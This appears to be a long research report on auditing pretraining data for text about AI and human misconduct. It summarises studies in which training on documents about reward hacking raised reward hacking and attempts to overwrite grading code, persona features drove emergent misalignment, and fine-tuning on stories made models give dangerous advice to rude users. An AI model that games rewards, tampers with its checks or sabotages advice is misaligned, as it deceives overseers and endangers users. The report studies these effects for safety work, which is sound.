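effect = log(p_Sure / p_Sorry) with the statements − log(p_Sure / p_Sorry) without them

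The average effect was 0.58, which multiplies the odds of an answer by about 1.8. This would raise a 1% chance of answering to just under 2%. Meinke and Evans put the result at 3%, but the effect is tiny either way. In a separate task on GPT-3 models, the influence of such statements increased surprisingly little with model size.

Statements can matter much more when later training rewards the behavior they describe. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write film reviews, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. Models trained on documents about the German-speaking Pangolin found the bonus, and after 500 steps 88% of their reviews were in German. Models trained on the same documents without those about Pangolin never found it. The description led the model to try German, and the reward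 then reinforced it. Text explaining how AI systems cheat in training could work in the same way.

### Training on documents about reward hacking

The Anthropic experiment that AI Futures Project played down comes closest to a test with real risk arguments. It concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One described a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets used similar vocabulary, and neither included a demonstration of reward hacking. The first set also contained general claims, for example that a language model focused on reward will naturally end up cheating.

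The researchers continued training several pretrained models on 150 million tokens of the first set or 92 million of the second, three times each. They then gave the models tasks with some temptation to cheat, such as planning a social media campaign that would be judged only on engagement. The models reasoned in a scratchpad that they had been told nobody would check. The table gives the percentage of responses showing each behaviour for the largest model in one series and for a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller Claude model.

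| Model and behaviour | No documents | "Claude never hacks" | "Claude often hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

The documents' claims clearly mattered, since a keyword search would hardly have told the two sets apart. But the reassuring documents also slightly increased reasoning about reward, probably because some of them explained that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn it. A document can therefore deny that AI systems cheat without giving them less reason to think about cheating.

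The results have some weaknesses. The second-largest model in the series didn't hack more after being given documents saying that Claude hacks, and the researchers don't know why. Some of the criteria were also loose enough that a well-meant but pompous description of a painting could count as hacking. A stricter test gave the model a chance to overwrite the code that graded its programming answers. After minimal further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the model given documents about cheating tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model given no documents.

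More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the marking code fell to zero or nearly zero, and deceptive behaviour returned to normal, except that one version of reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Ordinary reward hacking stayed slightly higher after every kind of post-training, though some differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the reassuring documents persisted after reinforcement learning but not after training on example conversations.

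Another experiment resembles the one with film reviews. Hu and colleagues took models whose post-training had reduced reasoning about reward to very low levels, then trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those previously trained on documents about Claude's cheating reasoned about reward far more often. The documents had left a tendency that ordinary tests didn't reveal.

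It is unclear how much of this applies to the web. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, which would be about 0.01% of a 500-billion-token corpus. A large corpus may well contain that much writing on AI risk, but it would be far less concentrated, and most of it would not name Claude. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, nevertheless concludes that people should limit public discussion of highly novel or catastrophic threats from AI. But the need for paraphrases suggests that a threat described in only one essay would be among the least likely to affect a model.

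### Whether discussing misconduct protects

People who write about AI misconduct usually explain why it is bad, and a model might learn that too. Tice and colleagues make this argument when they discuss filtering. They cite the results of their own aligned documents, work on toxic text making models easier to correct, and a technique called inoculation prompting. OpenAI similarly suggests that any text about AIs in moral difficulty makes alignment more salient.

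In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a normally bad act is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't draw wider conclusions about how to behave. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's finding that a one-line change to the instructions reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

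This finding gives only mixed support for keeping condemnations of misconduct in a corpus. The proposed explanation is that the model learns in pretraining to associate reward hacking with misalignment, so when later training teaches it to hack, it becomes misaligned in other ways too. Text that condemns reward hacking is a likely source of that association. If so, the same text could restrain a model that has never hacked but worsen misalignment in one whose training has already rewarded hacking.

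Another result from Tice and colleagues bears more directly on ordinary web text. They added aligned documents throughout training to both the filtered and the unfiltered corpus. If web discussion of AI misconduct protected models, those trained without it should have chosen the misaligned action more often. The base model chose it on 4% of matched questions with the filter and 9% without it. After post-training, the figures were 7% and 9%. When the aligned documents were added only after midtraining, the filtered model did worse after post-training, at 12% compared with 9%. These differences are small and inconsistent, so the web discussion seems to have had little effect on the models either way. However, the filter removed stories as well as arguments, and the added documents themselves explained what misconduct would look like, so every model in the comparison saw such explanations.

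The researchers suggest adding good examples, putting natural discussion of misalignment into a better context, and removing only the most harmful material. Testing whether context helps would require training models on the same risk arguments with and without an explanation of why the conduct they describe is wrong.

### Collections of safety writing

An auditor who wants examples of risk arguments can start from existing collections. Tice and colleagues used the StampyAI alignment research dataset, which gathers AI safety literature, and LessWrong-43k, which contains articles from LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years. They took 529 documents from these collections and from web pages containing science fiction terms, and labelled each as unrelated to AI, neutral about it, about misalignment, or (rarely) about AI behaving well. The 230 misalignment documents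 included stories of other non-human minds in conflict with people.

They used the labelled documents to build their keyword filter, aiming to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the pretraining data. The final version flagged 9.3%. Because they designed the filter around those documents, its success on them doesn't measure how many risk arguments it missed elsewhere.

Selecting by source is quick, and two auditors with the same list of websites will get the same documents. But a list that includes LessWrong would count its posts on statistics and personal habits and miss a newspaper column on killer robots. Documents from one source also tend to share a style, so if a model trained without LessWrong behaves better, the cause might be the missing arguments or the missing jargon. Tests can also overlap with the collection. Tice and colleagues based their matched questions on *AI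 2027* and 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, mostly from well-known safety writers, so a model trained on a collection of such writing might simply recognise the scenarios.

Selecting by content avoids these problems only if the method accounts for what the text means. The keyword filter flagged any document containing "Anthropic" or "transformer", whether or not it contained an argument. One flagged document, a news article about a public meeting on military uses of AI, is mostly policy news. Another is a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free networking course and the guest then claims that humans would be locked in genocidal conflict with any equally intelligent species. The guest is making an argument, but about "another intelligent human-like species", so a labeller would need the rest of the conversation to know whether the guest meant AI.

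The collections are most useful for training and testing a classifier that an auditor then runs on a random sample of the web. For that purpose, they need text from other sources, particularly newspaper columns and sceptics' essays, because a classifier whose only examples of risk arguments come from LessWrong may learn to identify LessWrong posts rather than risk arguments.

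## Human deception and power-seeking as models of conduct

Most of the liars, swindlers, blackmailers and usurpers in a pretraining corpus are human. If the persona selection model is right, a human example, such as a treasurer who keeps two sets of books, could influence the Assistant's conduct more than any robot does, and an audit that covered only text about AI would miss it.

Human deception and power-seeking are difficult to count because they appear almost everywhere. Characters lie in almost every novel, histories describe coups and broken treaties, newspapers report frauds and election campaigns, and business blogs explain how to conceal the lowest price you would accept. A codebook that included any passage in which someone misleads another person or tries to gain influence would cover much of the corpus. The share of such passages might also differ little between corpora, in which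 case it couldn't help explain why one model behaves worse than another. The auditor therefore needs to know which human misconduct is most likely to affect the Assistant. The evidence comes from looking inside models and from training them on stories.

### Villains and sarcasm inside the model

Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in others, can result from bad advice as well as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

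To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning. They added each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, one at a time, to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active in web text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

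Wang and colleagues' explanation is similar to the persona selection model. They argue that training on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, which also brings out those personas' other habits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the finding, describes personas as "types of people".

Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, six had to do with sarcasm or something close to it, such as long passages of mock advice or scathing reviews. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not false statements, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce false statements. An auditor who counts only deception and power-seeking will miss joke advice of the "what not to do" kind, which might matter just as much.

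In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of web text behind such features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features that could induce misalignment in four openly available models. Fictional villains came up repeatedly, as did coercive control (including first-person accounts of abuse) and mocking or cynical writing on many subjects. Many of the top documents were opinion posts or fan pages describing characters. Most of the features shared a theme of pursuing power and control, with ethical limits as obstacles.

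This gives some support for counting power-seeking, but a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. Vetter and colleagues also had to use a different corpus because the models' own corpora are secret. They tested whether the documents could cause misalignment by fine-tuning models on them. Human-written documents, tidied up and paired with suitable requests, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new requests and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate of misaligned answers reached about 10%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents produced about 4% misaligned answers on the same model.

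The subject matter had an effect only after a model had rewritten the text as an assistant's answers. The researchers can't tell whether the format or the machine-written style caused the effect. This may weaken the case for counting ordinary web text, although fine-tuning a finished chat model on a thousand documents is a poor approximation of pretraining on hundreds of millions.

Good characters seem to matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active during the harmful fine-tuning, and that strengthening them again can realign the model. Vetter and colleagues found the same in their models. In one of them, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Anyone counting human misconduct therefore also needs to count honest help, and helpful answers on forums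 are an obvious place to find it.

### A helper who retaliates

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the most direct test of whether stories about people change the Assistant. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In each story, one character asks another for help with something everyday, such as planning a trip. In the benign stories, both stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. The three versions of the training set had 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories.

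Another model then played a user and asked the Assistant for advice on matters absent from the stories, including insulin doses and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. In some conversations, the user insulted the Assistant partway through. After training with 100 sabotage stories, or 1.7% of the set, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. After training on benign stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The effect grew with the number of sabotage stories. With rude users, the rate of severe cases, in which the Assistant gave harmful advice confidently, was 9.1% after 100 sabotage stories and 27.5% after 2,000.

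Some of this may not be sabotage, since the model grading the conversations could also count cases where the assistant dropped its safe advice because an angry user disliked it. A second test therefore used fixed messages in which the insult was unrelated to the advice and the user asked neutrally about a safe option and a dangerous one. For instance, a parent who has mentioned an eight-month-old son asks whether to stir banana or honey into his oatmeal. (Honey can give infants botulism.) The model trained on 100 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option to rude users in close to 0% of cases, while the model trained on 2,000 did so in 8% to 64%, depending on the question.

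The result for 2,000 stories is therefore fairly secure, while the 16% might partly reflect an assistant that gives in too easily. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, gave harmful advice to rude users in 18.6% of conversations after 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% after 2,000. On the fixed messages, 100 stories were enough to produce dangerous recommendations in 3% to 22% of cases. But Kimi was also less reliable after benign stories alone, when it recommended the dangerous option 12.6% of the time on one question.

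Characters can also pass on attitudes they never act on. In another experiment, the helpers in the stories gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their posture and gestures hinted that they liked or disliked the work. Kimi then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories where the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% after stories where they seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. A labeller who recorded only conduct would have given all three sets of stories the same label. This is another reason to record motive in a separate field, for people as well as for AIs.

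### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

To learn which characters the Assistant takes after, the researchers gave different characters different harmless habits, which they call tracers. In one set of 8,000 stories, half were about a helpful, polite character and half were about a rival, such as a dismissive one. When someone tells them not to do something, the helpful character starts bringing up bees and the dismissive character starts bringing up crows. An assistant has no other reason to mention bees when a user asks it to leave hot dogs off a barbecue menu, so the animal shows which character the habit came from. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

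Kimi picked up the helpful character's tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The helpful character also had more influence than a sarcastic helper, a saboteur who gave bad advice from the start, a colleague who worked through problems as an equal, and a person asking for help. The gap was smallest for the person asking for help, where the rates were roughly 30% and 20%. The Assistant adopts traits more readily from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

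Resemblance matters for other personas as well. When a system prompt told the same models to be dismissive or sarcastic, they favoured the tracer of the dismissive or sarcastic character. They had evidently learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared.

This helps to reconcile the stories with the toxic persona, which is very unlike a polite assistant. The Assistant normally seems to draw most on people like itself, but if bad fine-tuning or a manipulative prompt makes it nastier, it may also draw on villains' habits. Villains would then matter mainly after such a change, while an otherwise decent adviser who retaliates when insulted could affect ordinary conversations directly.

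The researchers also tested a less obvious form of resemblance, the prestige of the helper's university. They wrote stories in which objects such as a branded mug or sweatshirt linked the helper to a university, and left the university's name blank. They then filled in either an elite university (such as Yale or Cambridge) or a non-elite one (such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State), so the stories otherwise came from the same pool. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' tracer in 49.6% of conversations and the non-elite helpers' in 21.7%.

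A character's university also affected which arguments the model accepted. When characters from elite universities argued for giving priority to future generations and the other characters argued for people alive today, 54.8% of the model's answers favoured future generations. When the universities were reversed, 21.1% did. Who makes an argument may therefore matter when labelling fictional arguments about AI.

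Models may defer to prestige, though *Believe It or Not* found that a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe. The researchers suggest that the Assistant is close to elite graduates in other ways, perhaps because it is an expert on so many subjects. They also mention that ChatGPT often answers MIT when asked where it would have gone to university. The elite helpers had more influence in all six versions, which used different animals and amounts of narration, but their lead ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi showed no clear difference under one set of training settings.

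### From fine-tuning to web text

In most of these experiments, a user asks for a story and the Assistant writes it. Because the Assistant is the writer, a character's habits could carry over to it more easily than in pretraining, where text isn't presented as the Assistant's reply to a user.

In one further experiment, the researchers removed the frame and trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, directly on the text of the stories. A base model has no Assistant to test, so they used example dialogues to make it play either a helpful, honest AI assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The AI assistant favoured the helpful character's tracer over those of all five rivals. Fred favoured the tracers of the dismissive and sarcastic characters, but he still favoured the helper's over those of the equal and the person asking for help.

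So the affinity effect doesn't depend on chat training. But this experiment covered only the quirks, and nobody has yet shown that plain documents pass on the sabotage. The transfer also became substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with pretraining-like text. All the stories were machine-written, and Vetter and colleagues found that machine-written text worked when human writing did not.

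In a preliminary finding, the Assistant did not pick up significantly more from stories about AIs than from stories about people. If that holds up, AI characters should not get extra weight in the count just for being AIs, and human characters could be the larger influence because there are far more of them. The finding would also complicate the persona selection model, since a story about two people is not direct evidence about the Assistant. The researchers prefer to describe the transfer as pattern matching. On this account, the model's internal state when someone insults a helpful character in a story is close enough to its state when a user insults the Assistant that the same behaviour follows.

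### Resemblance as a label field

An auditor who takes the affinity effect seriously should record how much each character resembles the Assistant. A single score from 1 to 5 would be easy to add to the codebook, but labellers would probably disagree about it, because one might be thinking of politeness and another of expertise. Two questions with concrete answers would work better:

- What is the character's role towards the other person? (gives help or advice, works as an equal, asks for help, none of these)
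- How does the character treat people apart from the misconduct? (helpful and polite, sarcastic, dismissive, hostile, unclear)

The words "apart from the misconduct" are essential because without them a labeller could reason that the Assistant is honest, so no liar resembles it, and give every passage in the category a low value for this field. The retaliating helper gives good advice until the insult and would get the top answer to both questions. A saboteur who seems friendly would too, even though he had less influence than the honest helper. The labels are only a rough guide to what a model will treat as similar.

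A third question could be whether the character has expertise, because the Assistant seems closest to professional roles in models' internal representations. Universities are too incidental to be worth labelling. Passages whose characters bear little resemblance to the Assistant should also stay in the data, since a different prompt can lead a model to adopt those characters' habits.

### Borrowing a definition of power-seeking

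Researchers have already labelled some of this conduct in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023), a set of text-based stories in which an AI agent pursues goals by choosing from a menu of actions, some of them unethical. According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents often used deception to reach their goals. Those trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restraint achieved the most and behaved worst. The agents are long out of date, but the labels are still a useful model for a codebook.

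As *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains, the benchmark marks each action for thirteen kinds of ethical violation and measures power separately. Power means the ability to influence the world, and it comes in four forms: physical energy (in watts), money, influence over others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's score averages their total over k playthroughs of a game:

power = (1/k) · Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_well-being + E_influence)

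Each E sums one form of power over all scenes in a playthrough. It makes sense to separate power from ethical violations, because people can gain power honestly and can lie without gaining power.

This measure of power, however, is far too broad for web text. It would count a plumber who gets paid, because he gains money, and a nurse, because she influences other people's well-being. A codebook could instead define power-seeking as trying to gain control over people or resources in a way that one's position does not allow or that the people affected have not accepted. This definition would include a coup but not an ordinary election campaign. The codebook could define deception as trying to make someone believe what one thinks is false. A seller who keeps quiet about his lowest price would not count unless he also falsely claimed to have a better offer.

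### Three definitions and five cases

Even with these limits, the category is large, but the auditor can narrow it further. The broadest definition covers any deception or power-seeking that a passage narrates or reports. A stricter one counts only cases where the agent has a helping or trusted role towards the person affected. The strictest also requires that the agent get away with it or that the text approve of it.

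| Case | Any deception or power-seeking | In a helping or trusted role | Also unpunished or approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful | Yes | Yes | No for the whole play, yes for a scene from the middle |
| A doctor bills patients for operations they didn't need, and goes to prison | Yes | Yes | No |
| An undercover officer keeps a drug gang's books for a year, and the judge commends her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
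| A poker manual explains when to bluff | No, unless it narrates a hand | No | No |
| A guest praises a burnt dinner | Yes | No | No |

Iago is an obvious villain to the audience, but Othello relies on him as an honest adviser, which makes him closer to the Assistant than he seems. He is punished only at the end of the play, so a training sequence that contains just the scene in which he stokes Othello's jealousy doesn't show the punishment. The label for punishment therefore needs a separate "not shown" value.

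The doctor is the clearest example of misconduct by someone whose job is to help. News reports of such cases tend to appear after an arrest, so the strictest definition would exclude most of them. It would still count the undercover officer, whose deception a court approved. The gang trusted her as its bookkeeper, so a model might learn from her case that an assistant may deceive the people it works with if some authority allows it. Although that concern is real, few auditors would want to count her case while excluding Iago and the doctor. They could exclude it by recording whether someone with legitimate authority approved the deception.

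A poker manual does not count under even the broadest definition of this category, because it gives instructions and the category covers conduct that a text shows or reports. A worked example in which a named player bluffs would count, but only under the broadest definition, because poker players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing.

White lies are probably the most common deception in fiction. A dinner guest who tells one isn't in a helping role, but a tutor who calls a weak essay brilliant is. She would meet all three definitions, even though readers may think she is being kind. Including her is a strength of defining the category by role, since an assistant that flatters its users does the same thing.

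Requiring a helping or trusted role has the best support, because it follows the affinity effect. The broadest definition is still worth reporting because the toxic persona responds to characters who are clearly not advisers. There is much less evidence for the strictest definition. The sabotage stories were narrated neutrally, so they can't show whether condemning the helper would have made a difference.

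### Aliens, genies and corporations

The acting-agent field already has a separate value for aliens, genies and other non-human minds, but there is little evidence about how much such minds influence the Assistant. The non-human examples from Marks and colleagues, such as Alexa, are much closer to AI than an alien is.

A character's role could matter more than whether the character is human. Ghosts and other fantastical characters are far from the Assistant in models' internals, which is a reason to give them little weight. But a genie's role is to receive requests and carry them out. If he grants a wish in a way that ruins the person who made it, he has let down someone who relied on him, so he meets the stricter definition as well as any doctor does, while an invading alien who never speaks to anyone doesn't meet it. Coders can answer the same questions about role and manner for all of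 these characters, and report their total separately from the totals for humans and AIs. Tice and colleagues' filter also caught some of these stories, so their experiment can't show what the aliens and genies contributed.

Labellers should record corporations separately from human agents. "The company hid the trial results for nine years" reports deception by an organisation that patients trusted, but it describes no person whose behaviour a model could imitate. If the article goes on to describe the manager who locked the results in a drawer, labellers should record him as a human agent and count only that passage as human misconduct.

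## How category boundaries change the estimates

Published figures for how much of a pretraining corpus concerns AI are rare. One is 9.30%, the share of a 500-billion-token web corpus that Tice and colleagues removed to train their filtered model. This share includes much more than descriptions of how AI systems behave, because the filtering rules were broad.

### A blocklist of 685 terms

The filter was a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for removal. It had nine categories.

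| Category | Number of terms | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Only with a term from one of the next four rows |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Only with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Only with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an entity |
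| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Only with an entity |
| Science fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Alone |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Alone |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Alone |

Under the first rule, which Tice and colleagues call instant filtering, a single mention of Skynet or OpenAI is enough for a document to match. Under the second, two-stage filtering, a document must contain both an entity and a negative term, but the two can appear anywhere in the text and need not be related. "The robot carried both children out of the dangerous building" matches, although it describes a robot helping people. So does a school robotics club's page about its goals for the season.

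The search also ignores capital letters and context. In AI, a transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, but the word would also trigger the filter on an electricity company's page about its substations.

The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. It isn't entirely clear what these are percentages of. The pretraining figure seems to be a share of tokens. After filtering, 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens were unique, and the other 46.5 billion (exactly 9.30%) were repeats that replaced the removed text. But 46.6 billion of the 50 billion midtraining tokens were unique, which implies the filter removed 6.8% of them, not 7.88%.

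The filter searches each document in full and removes all the tokens of any document that matches. A long novel is more likely than a short news item to contain both "robot" and "dangerous" somewhere, so the share of tokens flagged will tend to be higher than the share of documents flagged.

### Why 9.3% is not the share of text that portrays AI

Tice and colleagues built the list to catch all 230 of their labelled misalignment documents while flagging less than 10% of the training data, so the 9.30% result partly reflects the limit they chose. A 5% limit would have required a shorter or more selective list, and the same corpus would have appeared to contain about half as much AI text.

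They also deliberately favoured recall (the share of relevant documents that a filter catches) over precision (the share of caught documents that are relevant). This made sense for their experiment because they wanted a corpus with almost no text about AI and could replace anything they removed by mistake with other web text. They say the method is probably unsuitable for production training runs.

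Even a filter that matched the target category perfectly would have counted some text that isn't about AI, because that category includes novels about hostile aliens.

Three flagged documents that the researchers published show how varied the results are. One is the news article about a public meeting on military AI, which opens with a robot that searches for land mines, does what its operators want and harms nobody. Another is the podcast about genocidal conflict with a rival species, which the researchers took to mean AIs. The third is an article that makes a mild argument about AI risk. It praises AI for diagnosing cancer at a glance, warns that it becomes "dangerous snake oil" when people misapply it, and introduces six types that ethical developers should avoid. None of the three tells a story about an AI misbehaving. GPT-5.1 had also picked them out in a separate check, so they may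 well be more relevant than the average flagged document.

Most flagged documents matched the two-stage rule, which pairs an entity with a negative term. General AI terms were the next most common reason for flagging. Because the two-stage matches are spread thinly across about 43,000 possible pairs, "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were still among the most frequent single triggers.

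Two of the most frequent combinations were "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". Tice and colleagues describe these as related to AI safety, and MI presumably stands for machine intelligence. But documents about insurance can also contain "agents" and "risk", and in medicine MI usually means a heart attack. Such matches might help explain why biology is among the main subjects of the flagged documents.

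The account of the filter does not report its precision, and neither do the released data. Geodesic Research, the group behind the experiment, lists three datasets in its catalogue of models and data, *Alignment Pretraining Model Suite*: the aligned documents, the misaligned documents and the test questions. The catalogue does not include the 529 labelled documents or a count of matches for each of the nine categories. If 0.4% of documents narrated a misaligned AI and the filter caught every one, only about 4% of the documents it flagged would be such stories.

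A blocklist on a different subject produced almost the same figure. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used one to remove knowledge that could help people make biological weapons, and it took out about 10% of the training data. Both lists appear to have searched the same web text, because the unfiltered model in the AI experiment began as a model from that project. Far less than a tenth of the web explains how to make biological weapons, so the 10% figure overstates how much of the text does.

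### Merging two categories changes which corpus looks worst

A category that is too broad inflates a total and can also reverse a comparison between corpora, as the audit by Mendu and colleagues shows. They used a GPT-4o prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two cleaned-up corpora made from it, C4 and FineWeb. Toxic pages promote a harm, while Topical pages discuss one neutrally or critically.

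| Corpus | Toxic (% of pages) | Topical (% of pages) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| C4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| FineWeb | 3.9 | 10.6 | 14.5 |

Common Crawl has the most Toxic pages, about twice as many as C4, but the smallest total once Topical pages are added. These totals may be slightly too high, because a page that is Toxic for one harm and Topical for another could be counted twice. FineWeb would still have the largest total, since its Topical pages alone exceed either of the other totals.

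The Toxic category has the same problem on a smaller scale. Although Common Crawl and FineWeb have almost equal totals, sexual content accounts for 2.2 of Common Crawl's 4.1 percentage points but 0.9 points in FineWeb. Self-inflicted harm accounts for 0.9 points in Common Crawl and 1.6 in FineWeb, so a reader concerned about text that encourages self-harm has more reason to worry about FineWeb.

Mendu and colleagues attribute much of the difference in Topical pages to what the cleaning removed. C4 and FineWeb contain fewer shopping pages, so news, health and law make up a larger share of their pages. Removing text can raise a category's prevalence without adding pages to it. If 34 pages in 1,000 are Topical and a filter deletes 500 shopping pages, the Topical share doubles from 3.4% to 6.8%.

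Filtering could distort an audit of AI text. A developer who removes advertisements and shopping pages will delete many descriptions of helpful AI gadgets and few essays on AI takeover. The remaining AI text will then be more negative on average, even though the amount of negative text has barely changed.

### One sample, four ratios

An invented sample of 10,000 documents, 1,000 of which mention AI, shows how much an audit's conclusion can depend on category boundaries. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of the 1,000 fits only one description.

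| What the document does | Number |
|---|---|
| Narrates a misaligned AI | 40 |
| Argues that AI is dangerous | 60 |
| Reports harm by an ordinary system, such as biased hiring software | 100 |
| Narrates an aligned AI | 20 |
| Describes a useful AI product | 180 |
| Mentions AI neutrally | 600 |

Negative text about AI makes up 0.4% of documents if only the stories about misaligned AI count, 1% if the arguments are included, and 2% if the reported harms are included too. Counting every mention of AI, which is roughly what a blocklist does, gives at least 10%.

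The balance between negative and positive text changes even more. The last column converts the documents to tokens, assuming that stories average 5,000 tokens, arguments 2,000, news reports 600 and product descriptions 300.

| Counted as negative | Counted as positive | Ratio in documents | Ratio in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned stories | Aligned stories | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| Misaligned stories and arguments | Aligned stories | 5:1 | 3.2:1 |
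| Misaligned stories, arguments and reported harms | Aligned stories and products | 1:1 | 2.5:1 |
| Misaligned stories | Aligned stories and products | 1:5 | 1.3:1 |

From the same 1,000 documents, one auditor could report that negative text about AI outnumbers positive text five to one, and another could report the opposite. The second auditor's conclusion would reverse if they counted tokens instead of documents. Misaligned stories contain more tokens than all the positive text, because product descriptions are much shorter than stories.

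The ratios of 5:1 and 1:5 each count more kinds of text on one side than on the other. The first compares negative stories and arguments with positive stories alone, and the second compares negative stories alone with positive stories and product pages. A fair comparison applies the same standard to both sides. If a report of biased software counts as negative, a report of software that works should count as positive, which gives a ratio of 1:1. If only stories count, the ratio is 2:1.

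The sample doesn't allow a fair comparison of arguments, because it has a row for claims that AI is dangerous but none for claims that it is safe. This omission can make the corpus look more one-sided than it is. For example, if 30 of the 600 documents labeled neutral argue that fears about AI are overblown, counting them as positive changes the ratio from 5:1 back to 2:1.

Sampling error matters less here than the choice of definitions. With 40 and 20 stories, the 2:1 ratio has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2:1 to 3.4:1. A sample ten times as large would narrow that interval, but it would not bring the 5:1 and 1:5 results closer together. Auditors should therefore fix their definitions before they see any counts, so that neither they nor their critics can pick the ratio that suits their argument.

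### Why rare categories fill up with mistakes

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. In practice, both people and models make mistakes at the edges of a category, and if the category is rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

Two numbers describe a labeller's accuracy. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of documents in the category that the labeller finds. Specificity is the share of documents outside the category that the labeller correctly leaves out. If the true prevalence is p, the observed rate is:

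observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the true cases that the labeller finds, and the second is the false alarms. With a labeller that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 38 of the 40 misaligned stories (a prevalence of 0.4%) are found. The labeller also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,960 documents, about 100. The observed rate is therefore 1.38%, more than three times the true rate, and only 28% of the flagged documents belong in the category.

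The same labeller would do well with a common category.

| Category in the invented sample | True prevalence | Observed rate | Flagged documents that belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of AI | 10% | 10.4% | 91% |
| All negative text about AI | 2% | 2.9% | 66% |
| Misaligned stories | 0.4% | 1.38% | 28% |
| Stories in which an AI considers misconduct and rejects it (suppose there are 4) | 0.04% | 1.04% | 4% |

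False alarms also make differences between corpora look smaller. If a second corpus had twice the true prevalence of misaligned stories, 0.8% instead of 0.4%, its observed rate would be 1.75% instead of 1.38%, an increase of only about a quarter. Ratios between categories move towards 1:1 for the same reason. With these error rates, the labeller would flag about 138 documents as misaligned stories and 119 as aligned ones, so a true ratio of 2:1 would appear as 1.2:1.

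A labeller with 99% specificity can still judge the difficult cases poorly. Few labellers would mistake a recipe for a story about a treacherous AI. If all 100 false alarms come from the 960 other documents that mention AI, the labeller gets more than one in ten of those wrong. The false alarms would then be mostly arguments, news reports and product descriptions, the categories that the auditor was trying to keep separate. A vague codebook makes this worse. If it doesn't specify whether "the algorithm buried my post" portrays an AI, two careful labellers will flag different documents.

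### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true prevalence:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

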